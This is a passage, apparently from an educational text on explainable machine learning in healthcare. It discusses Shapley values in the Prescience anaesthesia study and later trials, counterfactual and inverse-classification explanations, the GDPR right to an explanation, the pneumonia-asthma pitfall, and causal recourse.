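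Prescience expresses risk as odds relative to normal. In one example, the patient's odds are 2.4 times normal. The display attributes a factor of 1.9 to high BMI, 1.4 to a low tidal volume (the amount of air per breath), 0.75 to a normal pulse and 1.2 to everything else. These factors multiply to 2.4 because the program computes Shapley values for the logarithm of the odds, and adding the logarithms of numbers corresponds to multiplying the numbers. For our example patient, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36, which would split into factors of 9.8 for glucose and 3.7 for BMI.

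To keep the display readable, the program treats all the features derived from one measurement as a single feature. It fills in absent features from 20 typical records that represent the whole data set, and produces an explanation in under five seconds. To check the explanations, the researchers replaced one measurement at a time with values from other cases and recorded how much the model's output changed. The results correlated strongly with the explanations for carbon dioxide in exhaled air (R² of 0.92) and oxygen in inhaled air (R² of 0.81), which is decent evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model for those two measurements.

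An explanation can be faithful to the model and still omit medically important factors. When the researchers asked four anaesthesiologists which factors they consider before an operation, lung disease ranked second and asthma fourth. The hospitals' records captured both poorly, and neither was important in the model. If an explanation doesn't list asthma, a doctor shouldn't conclude that the patient's asthma is harmless.

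### Five anaesthesiologists with and without help

Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience by replaying recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists, who estimated each patient's risk relative to normal. They used 198 cases for the initial prediction and 523 for the prediction during surgery. Each anaesthesiologist saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation for about half the cases and only the patient's data for the rest. Three had Prescience's help with one half of the cases and two had it with the other half, so nobody saw the same case under both conditions.

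The table gives the AUC for both tasks, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Prediction | Anaesthesiologists alone | Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement with Prescience was large and statistically significant for both tasks (p < 0.0001). But like the AICare study, this one was limited because it compared an explained prediction with no prediction. Prescience alone was more accurate than the anaesthesiologists using it, so they could have improved just as much by moving their estimates towards its own and ignoring the explanations. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors disagreed with Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations were meant to help the doctors recognise when to overrule the model,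 they didn't help enough.

The test was also easier than ordinary practice in some respects. For the cases during surgery, the researchers excluded borderline drops in oxygen, and about a third of the remaining cases had a drop in the next five minutes. The anaesthesiologists could also study the display without having to look after a patient. Only five took part, so the result may not apply to other anaesthesiologists, however many cases each of the five assessed.

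From these results, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that Prescience could help anaesthesiologists in the United States anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year. The estimate assumes that anaesthesiologists now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with help. The researchers add that many of the episodes may be preventable, because drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control account for 20% of the risk prediction. That doesn't follow, because the 20% describes how much the model relies on those features, and changing them may not change the patient's oxygen.

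The predicted risk rises when patients inhale less than 40% oxygen, as one would expect, but it also rises at high levels. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that other differences between the patients explain the second rise. For instance, anaesthesiologists may give more oxygen to patients who already worry them. If so, turning down the oxygen could lower the predicted risk but harm the patient.

The researchers called for trials during live operations. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned to refine the system further before hospitals could use it.

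### Randomised trials since Prescience

The closest later test took place at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, where anaesthesia clinicians in a control room review operations remotely. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of the trial, Periop ORACLE. For a random half of the reviews, clinicians consulted a display with the predicted risks of death and acute kidney injury, the features that contributed most, and their Shapley values. They then rated each risk on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

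*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. It measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Measure | With the display | Without the display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 |
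| AUC of clinicians' ratings for death | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| AUC of clinicians' ratings for kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 |

The display clearly brought the clinicians' estimates closer to the models', but neither improvement in accuracy was significant (p = 0.76 for death and 0.06 for kidney injury). This is surprising, since the models had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90 on earlier patients at the same hospital. Perhaps the models did worse on new patients, or the clinicians followed them in the wrong cases. A five-point scale also loses some of the detail in a numerical risk.

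The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Only 98 patients died, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC for death runs from −0.070 to 0.097. That interval includes 0.07, which Fritz and colleagues had chosen as the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Like the Prescience study, the trial didn't test the Shapley values separately from the predictions, because clinicians saw both together or neither.

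Periop ORACLE measured only how well clinicians predicted complications, but it was part of a larger trial, TECTONICS, that measured patients' health. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, compared usual care with advice from the control room in nearly 72,000 operations. The advice had no significant effect on deaths, respiratory failure, kidney injury or delirium. We can learn little about explanations from this result, because the control room combined case reviews, forecasts and alarms, and sent alerts about only some 2,000 of the roughly 36,000 patients in the group that was meant to benefit.

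*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients in the warning group had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. The trial didn't test Shapley values, so it shows that an early warning can be useful without them. Less time with low blood pressure also doesn't necessarily mean fewer complications that patients would notice, such as kidney damage.

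Wang, Song and Wang (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 for *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method in the field, but they found no prospective trial that compared the same predictions with and without explanations and measured surgical patients' outcomes. Their search was targeted and limited to anaesthesia, so such trials may exist in other specialties.

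New models continue to appear without this kind of evidence. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly the same problem as Prescience, but in children, and also uses past records. *Development and external evaluation of an interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction* offers a public web application that predicts organ failure in patients with acute pancreatitis and explains each prediction with SHAP. Four clinicians gave informal feedback on it, but the researchers state that they didn't evaluate its effect on care.

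### Whether Shapley values answer a user's question

Kumar and colleagues doubt that better trials would justify using Shapley values as a general method. They argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. With the average as the baseline, Shapley values explain why the example patient's risk is 0.80 instead of 0.375. No one asked for that comparison, and no patient in the example model has a risk of 0.375.

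Merrick and Taly had already suggested choosing the comparison deliberately. For example, a user can sensibly ask why her risk is higher than that of a patient with high glucose and normal BMI, and the answer is in the third row of the baseline table. This deals with much of the complaint, provided the user can choose the comparison and the model's predictions for the intermediate records make sense.

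A second complaint concerns models that don't simply add up their features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and a case has the values 10 and 0.1. The prediction is 1, and each feature receives 0.5, although one value is 100 times the other. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative. The equal split is arguably reasonable, since setting either feature to its average would reduce the prediction to zero. But a user who sees only one number per feature can't tell that the model multiplies them.

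Three papers from 2023 make a more radical objection based on logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones have zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that for yes/no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* suggests that the problem is averaging over every set of features, some of which shouldn't count.

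Suppose a model outputs 1 if glucose or BMI is high and 0 otherwise, the four combinations are equally common, and a patient has high glucose and normal BMI. High glucose guarantees the output, so BMI is irrelevant by this definition. Yet glucose receives a Shapley value of 0.375 and BMI receives −0.125. BMI's value is negative because someone who knew only that the patient's BMI was normal would expect a lower output. The −0.125 is misleading if the user wants to know what settled the prediction, but correct if the user wants to know how each fact changes one's expectations. A ranking that puts an irrelevant feature above a relevant one is harder to defend, since most users would read it as an order of importance.

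Users may not know which of these they are seeing. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. However, when Lundberg and colleagues compared TreeExplainer with people's own explanations of simple models in 12 scenarios, methods based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all of them. Lundberg and colleagues also combined explanations from many cases to find which features were making a hospital's model less accurate over time. Developers do have this question, and it helps here that the shares add up.

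Shapley values are least suited to deciding what to change. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one feature, x, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². Both x and the score average 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is also 2. Raising x further would lower the score, to 1 at x = 2, though someone might infer the opposite from the large positive Shapley value.

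The example patient's doctor could make a similar mistake by reading the 0.25 for BMI as the effect of normalising it. The doctor would then expect the risk to fall from 0.80 to 0.55, still above the threshold of 0.50, and might dismiss the idea of normalising the patient's BMI. If her BMI were normal, the model would actually predict 0.40 and put her in the low-risk class.

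## Counterfactual explanations and the smallest change that alters a decision

The doctor who dismissed the idea of normalising her patient's BMI needed to know what the model would predict if BMI alone changed. A counterfactual explanation answers this kind of question by giving a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have granted it if her income had been £45,000.

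The applicant can use this statement without knowing anything about how the model works. According to Wachter and colleagues, it can help her understand the decision, contest it, or change something before she applies again. For example, if she actually earns £47,000, she has found an error in the lender's data.

### Searching for the nearest input

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. Wachter and colleagues keep the trained weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For a person with the record x, they look for the record x′ that solves

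min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the desired prediction, and d is the distance between the two records. The first term is large if the new prediction is far from y′, and the second is large if the record has changed a lot. λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the prediction is close enough to y′.

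The distance determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, one finds the feature's median, measures how far each person is from the median, and takes the median of those distances. If five patients have glucose levels of 90, 100, 110, 130 and 200, the median is 110 and the MAD is 20, so lowering someone's glucose by 40 counts as a distance of 2. The standard deviation would be about 39, mostly because of the one patient at 200. The MAD is much less sensitive to such extreme values.

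Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones favours explanations that change few features. Suppose a patient's risk has to fall by 0.30, and lowering glucose by one MAD reduces it by 0.10, while lowering BMI by one MAD reduces it by 0.08. Lowering glucose alone by three MADs gives a distance of 3, and any mixture of the two that reduces risk by the same amount gives a larger distance. With squared changes, the smallest distance would come from lowering both, glucose by about 1.8 MADs and BMI by about 1.5.

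The search adjusts all the features at once, so it can find combinations that Prospector's ranking misses. But it can also get stuck. In the model where the risk falls only if glucose and BMI both change, the slope is zero at the patient's own record, so a search that starts there doesn't move. Wachter and colleagues start each search from several random records and keep the best result.

### The largest contributor and the easiest sufficient change

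For the example patient, removing high BMI alone lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.40, and removing high glucose alone lowers it to 0.20, so either change takes her below the threshold of 0.50. LIME and Shapley values both correctly rank glucose as the larger contributor to her score. But if she would find it easier to lower her BMI, BMI is the better one to change.

The answer also depends on the threshold. If the clinic acted on any risk of 0.30 or more, lowering her BMI alone would no longer be enough, but lowering her glucose alone still would be. Her Shapley values would stay the same, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

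When two changes have the same distance, the one the search suggests depends on the target. Suppose half of all patients have high glucose and half have high BMI, both coded as 0 or 1, so that each change has a distance of 2. Changing BMI gives a prediction of 0.40 and changing glucose gives 0.20, so the search picks BMI if the target is 0.50 and glucose if it is 0.20. If fewer than half of the patients have high glucose, the MAD for glucose is zero and the formula divides by zero, so a developer has to find another scale for rare yes/no features.

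### Law students and women at risk of diabetes

Wachter and colleagues first tried their method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), LSAT entrance exam score, and race. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average predicted grade. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the answer varied greatly with how distance was measured.

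| | GPA | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared distance, no rescaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared distance, rescaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute distance, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American GPAs normally go up to about 4, so no student could follow the first suggestion. The search tended to change the GPA rather than the exam score because GPAs have a much smaller range, so a change of a few points counted as small. The last version changes only the exam score, which makes it the easiest to explain to the student.

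For both Black students in the example, the suggested changes included becoming white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's predictions for these students depended on their race. The white student's counterfactual left race unchanged even though the model used race, so a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that the model ignores it.

The second test used a network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features. The search aimed for a risk score of 0.5 and was limited to the range of values in the training data. One woman's explanation was that her score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a glucose test were 154.3. With a threshold of 0.50, she would still be high-risk, so a search meant to reverse a decision should aim a little beyond the threshold. She also can't set her insulin level directly. She would have to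 change something else, such as her diet or medication, and the explanation doesn't include that change.

### Fixed features, costs and a budget

Dividing by the MAD treats a feature as easy to change if it varies a lot from person to person. Age varies a lot, so becoming ten years younger may count as a small change. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation has to consider which features a person can change, but users of their formula have to account for this themselves.

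Researchers at the University of Iowa had already built such limits into a search. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, use the term "inverse classification" for finding the changes that make a desired class most likely. They divide a patient's features into three groups:

- Unchangeable features, such as age.
- Directly changeable features, such as diet and smoking.
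- Indirectly changeable features, such as blood glucose, which respond to the direct ones.

The program chooses new values only for the second group. It then estimates the third group from the other two, giving most weight to training patients with similar habits and fixed features. In symbols, it minimises

f(x_U, H(x′_D, x_U), x′_D), subject to Σᵢ cᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ B

where U stands for the unchangeable features and D for the directly changeable ones, H estimates the indirect ones, cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, and B is the total budget. An increase can have a different cost from a decrease, and each feature has a lowest and a highest permitted value.

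The weighted sum of changes closely resembles the distance of Wachter and colleagues, except that a doctor or patient sets the weights, whereas Wachter and colleagues derive them from the data using the MAD. Wachter and colleagues also fix the prediction and look for the smallest change that achieves it, while Lash and colleagues fix the amount of change and look for the lowest risk achievable with it. The method of Lash and colleagues suits a patient who wants to know what a moderate effort could achieve. It may leave her just above the threshold, which matters more to a loan applicant than to someone who only wants a lower risk.

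Lash and colleagues applied the method to 12,907 people from a long-running American study of heart disease. A specialist in cardiovascular disease helped them assign the features and costs. One randomly chosen person, Patient 15, had a predicted risk of 32%, which the recommended changes lowered to 3%. With a small budget, the program recommended more dark or wholegrain bread and fewer cigarettes. As the budget grew, it added fruit and vegetables, then less salt, more fibre and finally nuts.

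Doctors give almost everyone this advice already. The program could still help people decide what to do first, since few will make seven changes at once. But the order depends on how hard each change is for the person, so a smoker who finds it very hard to give up cigarettes should get a different list from one who doesn't.

Lash and colleagues checked the predicted reductions by scoring the changed records with a second model, trained on patients whose records had played no part in the recommendations. This guards against changes that lower the prediction only because of a quirk in the first model. It doesn't show that the changes would prevent heart disease, because no patient made them.

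The researchers also compared a version of the program that could move a feature only in the direction the specialist considered beneficial with one that could move it either way. For one combination of model and search method, the less restricted version lowered the average predicted risk clearly further. Lash and colleagues suspect noise in the data and advise caution about this result, since the additional changes might contradict what the specialist would recommend.

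### Patients 29 and 8584

The method that produced Patient 15's recommendations used gradients, so it didn't work for models such as random forests, whose scores change in jumps. In *Generalized Inverse Classification*, Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016) replaced the gradients with methods that try many altered records and keep improving the best ones. For Patient 29, the recommended changes lowered the predicted risk from 55% to less than 30%, but there were 22 of them.

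A list of 22 changes is of little use to most patients. The list is probably this long partly because this version penalized the square of each change, so many small changes carried a smaller total penalty than a few large ones, as with the squared distance above. Lash and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changes in future work.

Such methods also tend to treat changes as immediate. In *Realistic risk-mitigating recommendations via inverse classification*, Lash and Street (2016) describe Patient 8584, whose predicted risk of cardiovascular disease rose from 22% at one medical examination to 36% at the next. Doctors diagnosed the disease before the third. Lash and Street argue that watching the risk rise was informative but didn't help the patient, who needed to know how to reduce it.

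A patient who starts to exercise now will be older by the time it has much effect. Lash and Street therefore calculate the new risk from the recommended habits and the patient's age and other unchangeable features at the next examination. They also include the risk predicted at earlier examinations as an unchangeable feature, to account for the patient's history, such as years of poor diet before the diet improved.

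With both adjustments, the recommendations lowered the average predicted risk only slightly. There was little room for a reduction because only about 2% of patients developed the disease between one examination and the next. Lash and Street report averages and give no recommendations for Patient 8584, whose case motivates the paper, so we don't know whether the method would have produced a useful recommendation for that patient.

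A later version, *Personalized Cardiovascular Disease Risk Mitigation via Longitudinal Inverse Classification* (Lash and Street, 2020), proposes that patients set costs according to their own preferences. Someone who would rather exercise than change her diet could give exercise a lower cost. The paper also concludes that adopting the recommendations earlier leads to a significantly lower predicted risk later.

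### Plausible changes and physicians' judgements

The nearest record with a different prediction may not describe any possible patient. Wachter and colleagues point out that their search is nearly the same as a known method for making image classifiers mislabel pictures, which finds the smallest change to a picture that alters the classifier's label. The result is often a tiny, barely visible adjustment to many pixels. It is formally a counterfactual, but a user can't learn from it what distinguishes the two classes.

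One safeguard is to check whether the training data include people who resemble the changed record. Lash and colleagues count these neighbours and measure how much their predictions vary. On average, the changed records had good support up to a certain budget for changes and less beyond it. A program could refuse to recommend changes that lead to a region with few real patients, although Lash and colleagues only suggest this as a future constraint.

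Related features are harder to handle. Wachter and colleagues change each feature independently of the others, partly because people may use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. If a clerk has mistyped a patient's weight, correcting it won't change the patient's blood pressure, so it makes sense to hold blood pressure fixed. But if the patient actually loses weight, her blood pressure may well change too. A counterfactual that is useful for checking a record can therefore be a poor prediction of what would happen if the patient changed. Wachter and colleagues accept that medical professionals choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

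Plausible counterfactuals are especially hard to produce for measurements taken over time. Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues, in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, start from how physicians discuss decisions. A physician might say that she would have given a patient a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, if the pressure had been lower and falling. Her counterfactual involves the trend in blood pressure as well as its level. Lowering one reading in the middle of a steady series would produce a sudden dip that is unlikely in a real patient.

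Nagesh and colleagues say that a counterfactual in a clinical setting should be physiologically plausible, relevant to the task, and sparse, meaning that it changes little. Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild realistic records from them. Searching among the rebuilt records is less likely to produce an impossible set of readings than a search that can alter each reading separately.

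The new method produced counterfactuals about 100 times faster than earlier methods, and they were more probable given the original data. Three physicians rated them about twice as plausible and relevant as those from earlier methods. This is encouraging, but three physicians are very few, and a relative improvement is little evidence of how many explanations were good enough to use. The ratings also don't show whether the explanations would help physicians make better decisions.

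### The right to an explanation in Europe

Wachter and colleagues had a legal reason for proposing counterfactuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, they read this as requiring only a general overview of the system, because the regulation mentions explaining individual decisions only in a non-binding introductory passage. They presented counterfactuals as something companies could offer voluntarily, without revealing their models. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in its 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles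 that had actually produced the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. These rules cover decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so they often won't apply to a doctor who considers a risk score and then decides for herself.

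### Who chooses among the counterfactuals

Most predictions have many counterfactuals. The example patient's prediction would change with a normal BMI, normal glucose, or both. All three counterfactuals are true, but a doctor who hears only one will probably concentrate on the feature it mentions. Whoever writes the explanation therefore influences what the doctor does next, even without saying anything false.

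This matters most when the explainer's interests differ from those of the person affected. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, argue that companies have an incentive to make explanations useful to decision makers, such as physicians, but not to the people subject to the decisions. They mention insurers that use opaque algorithms to deny patients necessary treatment. Such an insurer could truthfully tell a patient that it would have approved the treatment if she were younger, without mentioning that one more test result would also have been enough. She would then think she could do nothing. Similarly, a lender whose model uses race could always choose a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's income.

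Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may point to a fact that is correct and that the person can't change. They suggest providing several different ones, which their method can collect by searching from random starting points. This helps, but a person with 20 changeable features has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to consider changing, so someone still has to shorten the list. Wachter and colleagues also note that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible situations without reaching agreement. The explainer therefore has no neutral "closest" alternative to rely on and must still choose which ones to present.

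Giving users more counterfactuals may not make an explanation easier to use. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges found counterfactual explanations unintuitive and of limited help in understanding a legal case.

The objection shows that a counterfactual is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be faithful to the model. Anyone with access to the model can confirm a counterfactual by running the changed record once, but can't confirm a LIME weight that way. The better response is to let someone whose interests are at stake choose the counterfactual. A patient can set the costs herself, as Lash and Street propose, or try out changes with sliders like Prospector's. A regulator could also run its own search of a lender's model for counterfactuals that change only race.

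Lenders are likely to resist letting applicants test any change, since applicants may learn to manipulate the system. That concern is reasonable if the model relies on features that applicants can alter without becoming more likely to repay.

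## The pneumonia model and why a lower prediction may not mean a healthier patient

When an applicant raises her credit score without becoming more likely to repay, she mainly harms the lender. But if a patient lowers her predicted risk without getting healthier, she is the one harmed, because she and her doctor may stop looking for a treatment that works. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that could have endangered new patients even though they were accurate on past ones.

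### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature, reached 0.77.

The researchers also tried a less accurate model made of if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked the project's doctors about it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and doctors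 then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

Neither account gives figures for how soon asthmatics reached a hospital or how many went to intensive care, so the explanation relies on the doctors' judgement. The explanation is still far more plausible than the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

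An invented example shows how such a rule can be accurate and dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma and pneumonia come to a hospital. Doctors send 900 of them to intensive care, where 45 (5%) die, and treat the other 100 less intensively, of whom 25 (25%) die. In total, 70 of the 1,000 die, so a model trained on these records predicts a 7% risk for asthmatics, and this prediction is accurate on a test set from the same hospital. If the hospital then sends asthmatics home because of the 7% prediction, their risk rises to 25% or more.

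Caruana and colleagues mention several ways to correct the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthmatics. But the researchers couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers therefore preferred logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see this in the weight for asthma and change it.

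### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model. It calculates the log odds of death, which is the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving:

log odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline shared by everyone, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how much feature j adds at each value. These curves can take whatever shape fits the data, whereas logistic regression requires straight lines. The last sum covers a few interacting pairs of features, and a reader can view each pair as a coloured map.

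The example patient's classifier fits this form. The baseline is −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 0.10. High glucose adds 1.79 and high BMI adds 0.81, which would raise the risk to 0.60. Having both adds another 0.98, bringing the total to about 1.4, or a risk of 0.80.

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for 10 pairs of features, and the asthma term lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, an effect nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care.

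Some curves revealed oddities in the records. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data had coded every normal rate as 0. The model predicted a lower risk for patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test, which checks kidney function, probably because doctors rarely order it for people who look healthy.

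An additive model needs no separate method such as LIME to explain a prediction. The program lists the value of each term the model adds up for the patient. Caruana and colleagues did this with a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had over 4,000 terms, too many to read, but only a few matter much for any one patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest terms were all for drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together these terms multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than four.

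The table gives the AUC of five models on test patients. LogitBoost, like a random forest, combines many simple models, which makes it hard to interpret.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

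The differences for pneumonia are too small for the ranking to mean much, but using a readable model evidently reduced accuracy little or not at all on these two tasks. The comparison includes no neural network. Caruana says the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data, but we can't infer from that how it would compare with a modern network, or with any network on images.

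To correct the asthma term, an expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 for a patient whose total is −2.2, a predicted risk of 10%. Deleting the term raises her predicted risk to 13%, while changing it to +0.5 raises it to 20%. The expert can't tell from the records which is right, because few asthmatics went without the usual care, and those who did were probably the mildest cases. Editing therefore replaces a dangerous pattern with an expert's estimate. Caruana and colleagues don't report how an edited model performed.

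Caruana warns that leaving asthma out of the data before training doesn't solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing, partly indicate who has asthma, so the model could still learn the same pattern from them in a less obvious form. If asthma stays in the data, more of the pattern ends up in a single term that an expert can recognise and remove.

### Scores, other patients and this patient

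The asthma case separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Is it true of asthma? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score would fall if this value changed | Yes, adding asthma to a record lowers the score | Run the model on the changed record |
| Patients with this value fare better | Yes, a smaller share of asthmatics died | Compare past patients |
| Changing this value would make this patient better | No, developing asthma wouldn't help anyone survive pneumonia | Run an experiment, or use knowledge of causes |

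Prospector's suggested changes and counterfactual searches show only what would lower the model's score. Deleting chemotherapy from the record of the patient with a 93% risk of readmission would lower her score, but that would be an absurd reason to stop her treatment.

A claim that a change would help a patient is about an intervention, which means setting a value rather than just observing it. Past records are a poor guide to the effects of an intervention when something else influences both the value and the outcome, which is called confounding. In the invented hospital, 5% of the asthmatics in intensive care died, compared with 25% of the other asthmatics. If doctors sent the sickest patients to intensive care, more than 25% of those patients would have died without it, so the comparison understates the benefit. The confounder is the severity of the illness, which affects both who gets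 intensive care and who dies.

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, which avoids confounding. But Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care just to collect better training data is usually unethical. Researchers then have to work with ordinary records and make assumptions about causes.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the decision the model is used for. Caruana notes that the pattern would make an insurer's financial forecasts more accurate, because the insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit is about to change that care, so it needs to know what would happen to a patient if it sent her home. A model of past deaths doesn't estimate this.

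### Two treatments for the example patient

For the example patient, the counterfactual that changes only BMI lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40. But if losing weight would also bring her glucose down to normal, her score would fall to 0.10. In that case, the counterfactual is still correct about the record with only BMI changed, but losing weight would not produce that record.

Now suppose that her high glucose is only a sign of the disease, and that a drug lowers it without affecting the disease. Her score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the clinic may stop monitoring her. She is as likely to become ill as before, and she now has the drug's side effects.

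The classifier is the same in both cases. Nothing in its four predictions shows whether weight affects glucose or whether glucose affects the disease.

### Causal recourse

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with the knock-on effects of an action, such as the effect of weight loss on glucose. They argue that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Instead of searching for the nearest record with a different prediction, they search for the cheapest set of actions:

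minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's record, h is the classifier's decision, A is a set of actions, and x_A is the record after those actions and all their effects on the other features. Calculating x_A requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each feature depends on its causes.

In the paper's example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary. The method then works as follows:

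1. It uses her record to find what is particular to her. Her salary accounts for $22,500 of her savings, so $2,500 must come from elsewhere.
2. It sets her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. It recalculates the features that depend on salary. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, although the ordinary counterfactual gives a figure of $25,000.

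Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that doesn't work. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who follow a counterfactual recommendation to move their rice paddy to a higher elevation. The temperature is lower there, so the predicted yield may not change.

The equations also have to describe whether an action overrides a feature's usual causes or only adds to them. An insulin injection, for example, adds to a patient's insulin level but doesn't switch off the body's own regulation of it. Some features can't be changed directly but still change when others do, as a credit score changes with savings. Lash and colleagues treated blood glucose as such a feature, but estimated it from similar patients instead of from causal equations.

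In a test on German credit data, the ordinary counterfactual for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which counted as 42% less effort. For 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. But Karimi and colleagues assumed which features cause which and estimated the equations relating them from the same kind of data. The reductions in effort are real only if those assumptions are right, and the researchers didn't test them on applicants.

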